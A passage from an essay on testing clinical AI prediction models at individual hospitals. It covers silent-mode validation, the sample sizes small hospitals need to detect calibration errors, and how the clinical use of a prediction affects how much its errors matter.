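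In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues conclude that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it, and repeat the test regularly. They suggest starting with past records, then running the model in "silent mode", where staff record its predictions but do not act on them. They would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because care and record-keeping differ so much. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues similarly argue that demanding broad generalisability can lead people to overlook models that would be useful in one place.

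The number of patients limits local testing. A hospital with 30 cases a year would need more than 13 years to collect the 408 outcomes in the COVID-19 example, and its patients and treatments would change in the meantime. Such a hospital has to rely partly on tests done elsewhere, so it needs to know how the patients in those tests compare with its own.

A small hospital can still check for large errors. The standard error of the logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio is √((1 − φ) / (Nφ)), where N is the number of patients and φ is the proportion who have the outcome. If 10% have the outcome, 225 patients give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.68 to 1.48 around a ratio of 1. The hospital with 30 cases a year could collect data on 225 patients in nine months of silent running. This would be enough to detect a model that predicts twice as many cases as occur, but not one whose predicted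 total is off by a fifth.

The decision also depends on what doctors will do with the prediction. If they order a further test whenever the risk exceeds 10%, a patient whose true risk is 20% gets the same care whether the model predicts 20% or 30%. The error matters much more if a doctor quotes the figure to a patient who is deciding whether to have surgery. A hospital could therefore reasonably use a model to select patients for further tests while continuing to check its probabilities, but wait for better evidence before showing them to patients.
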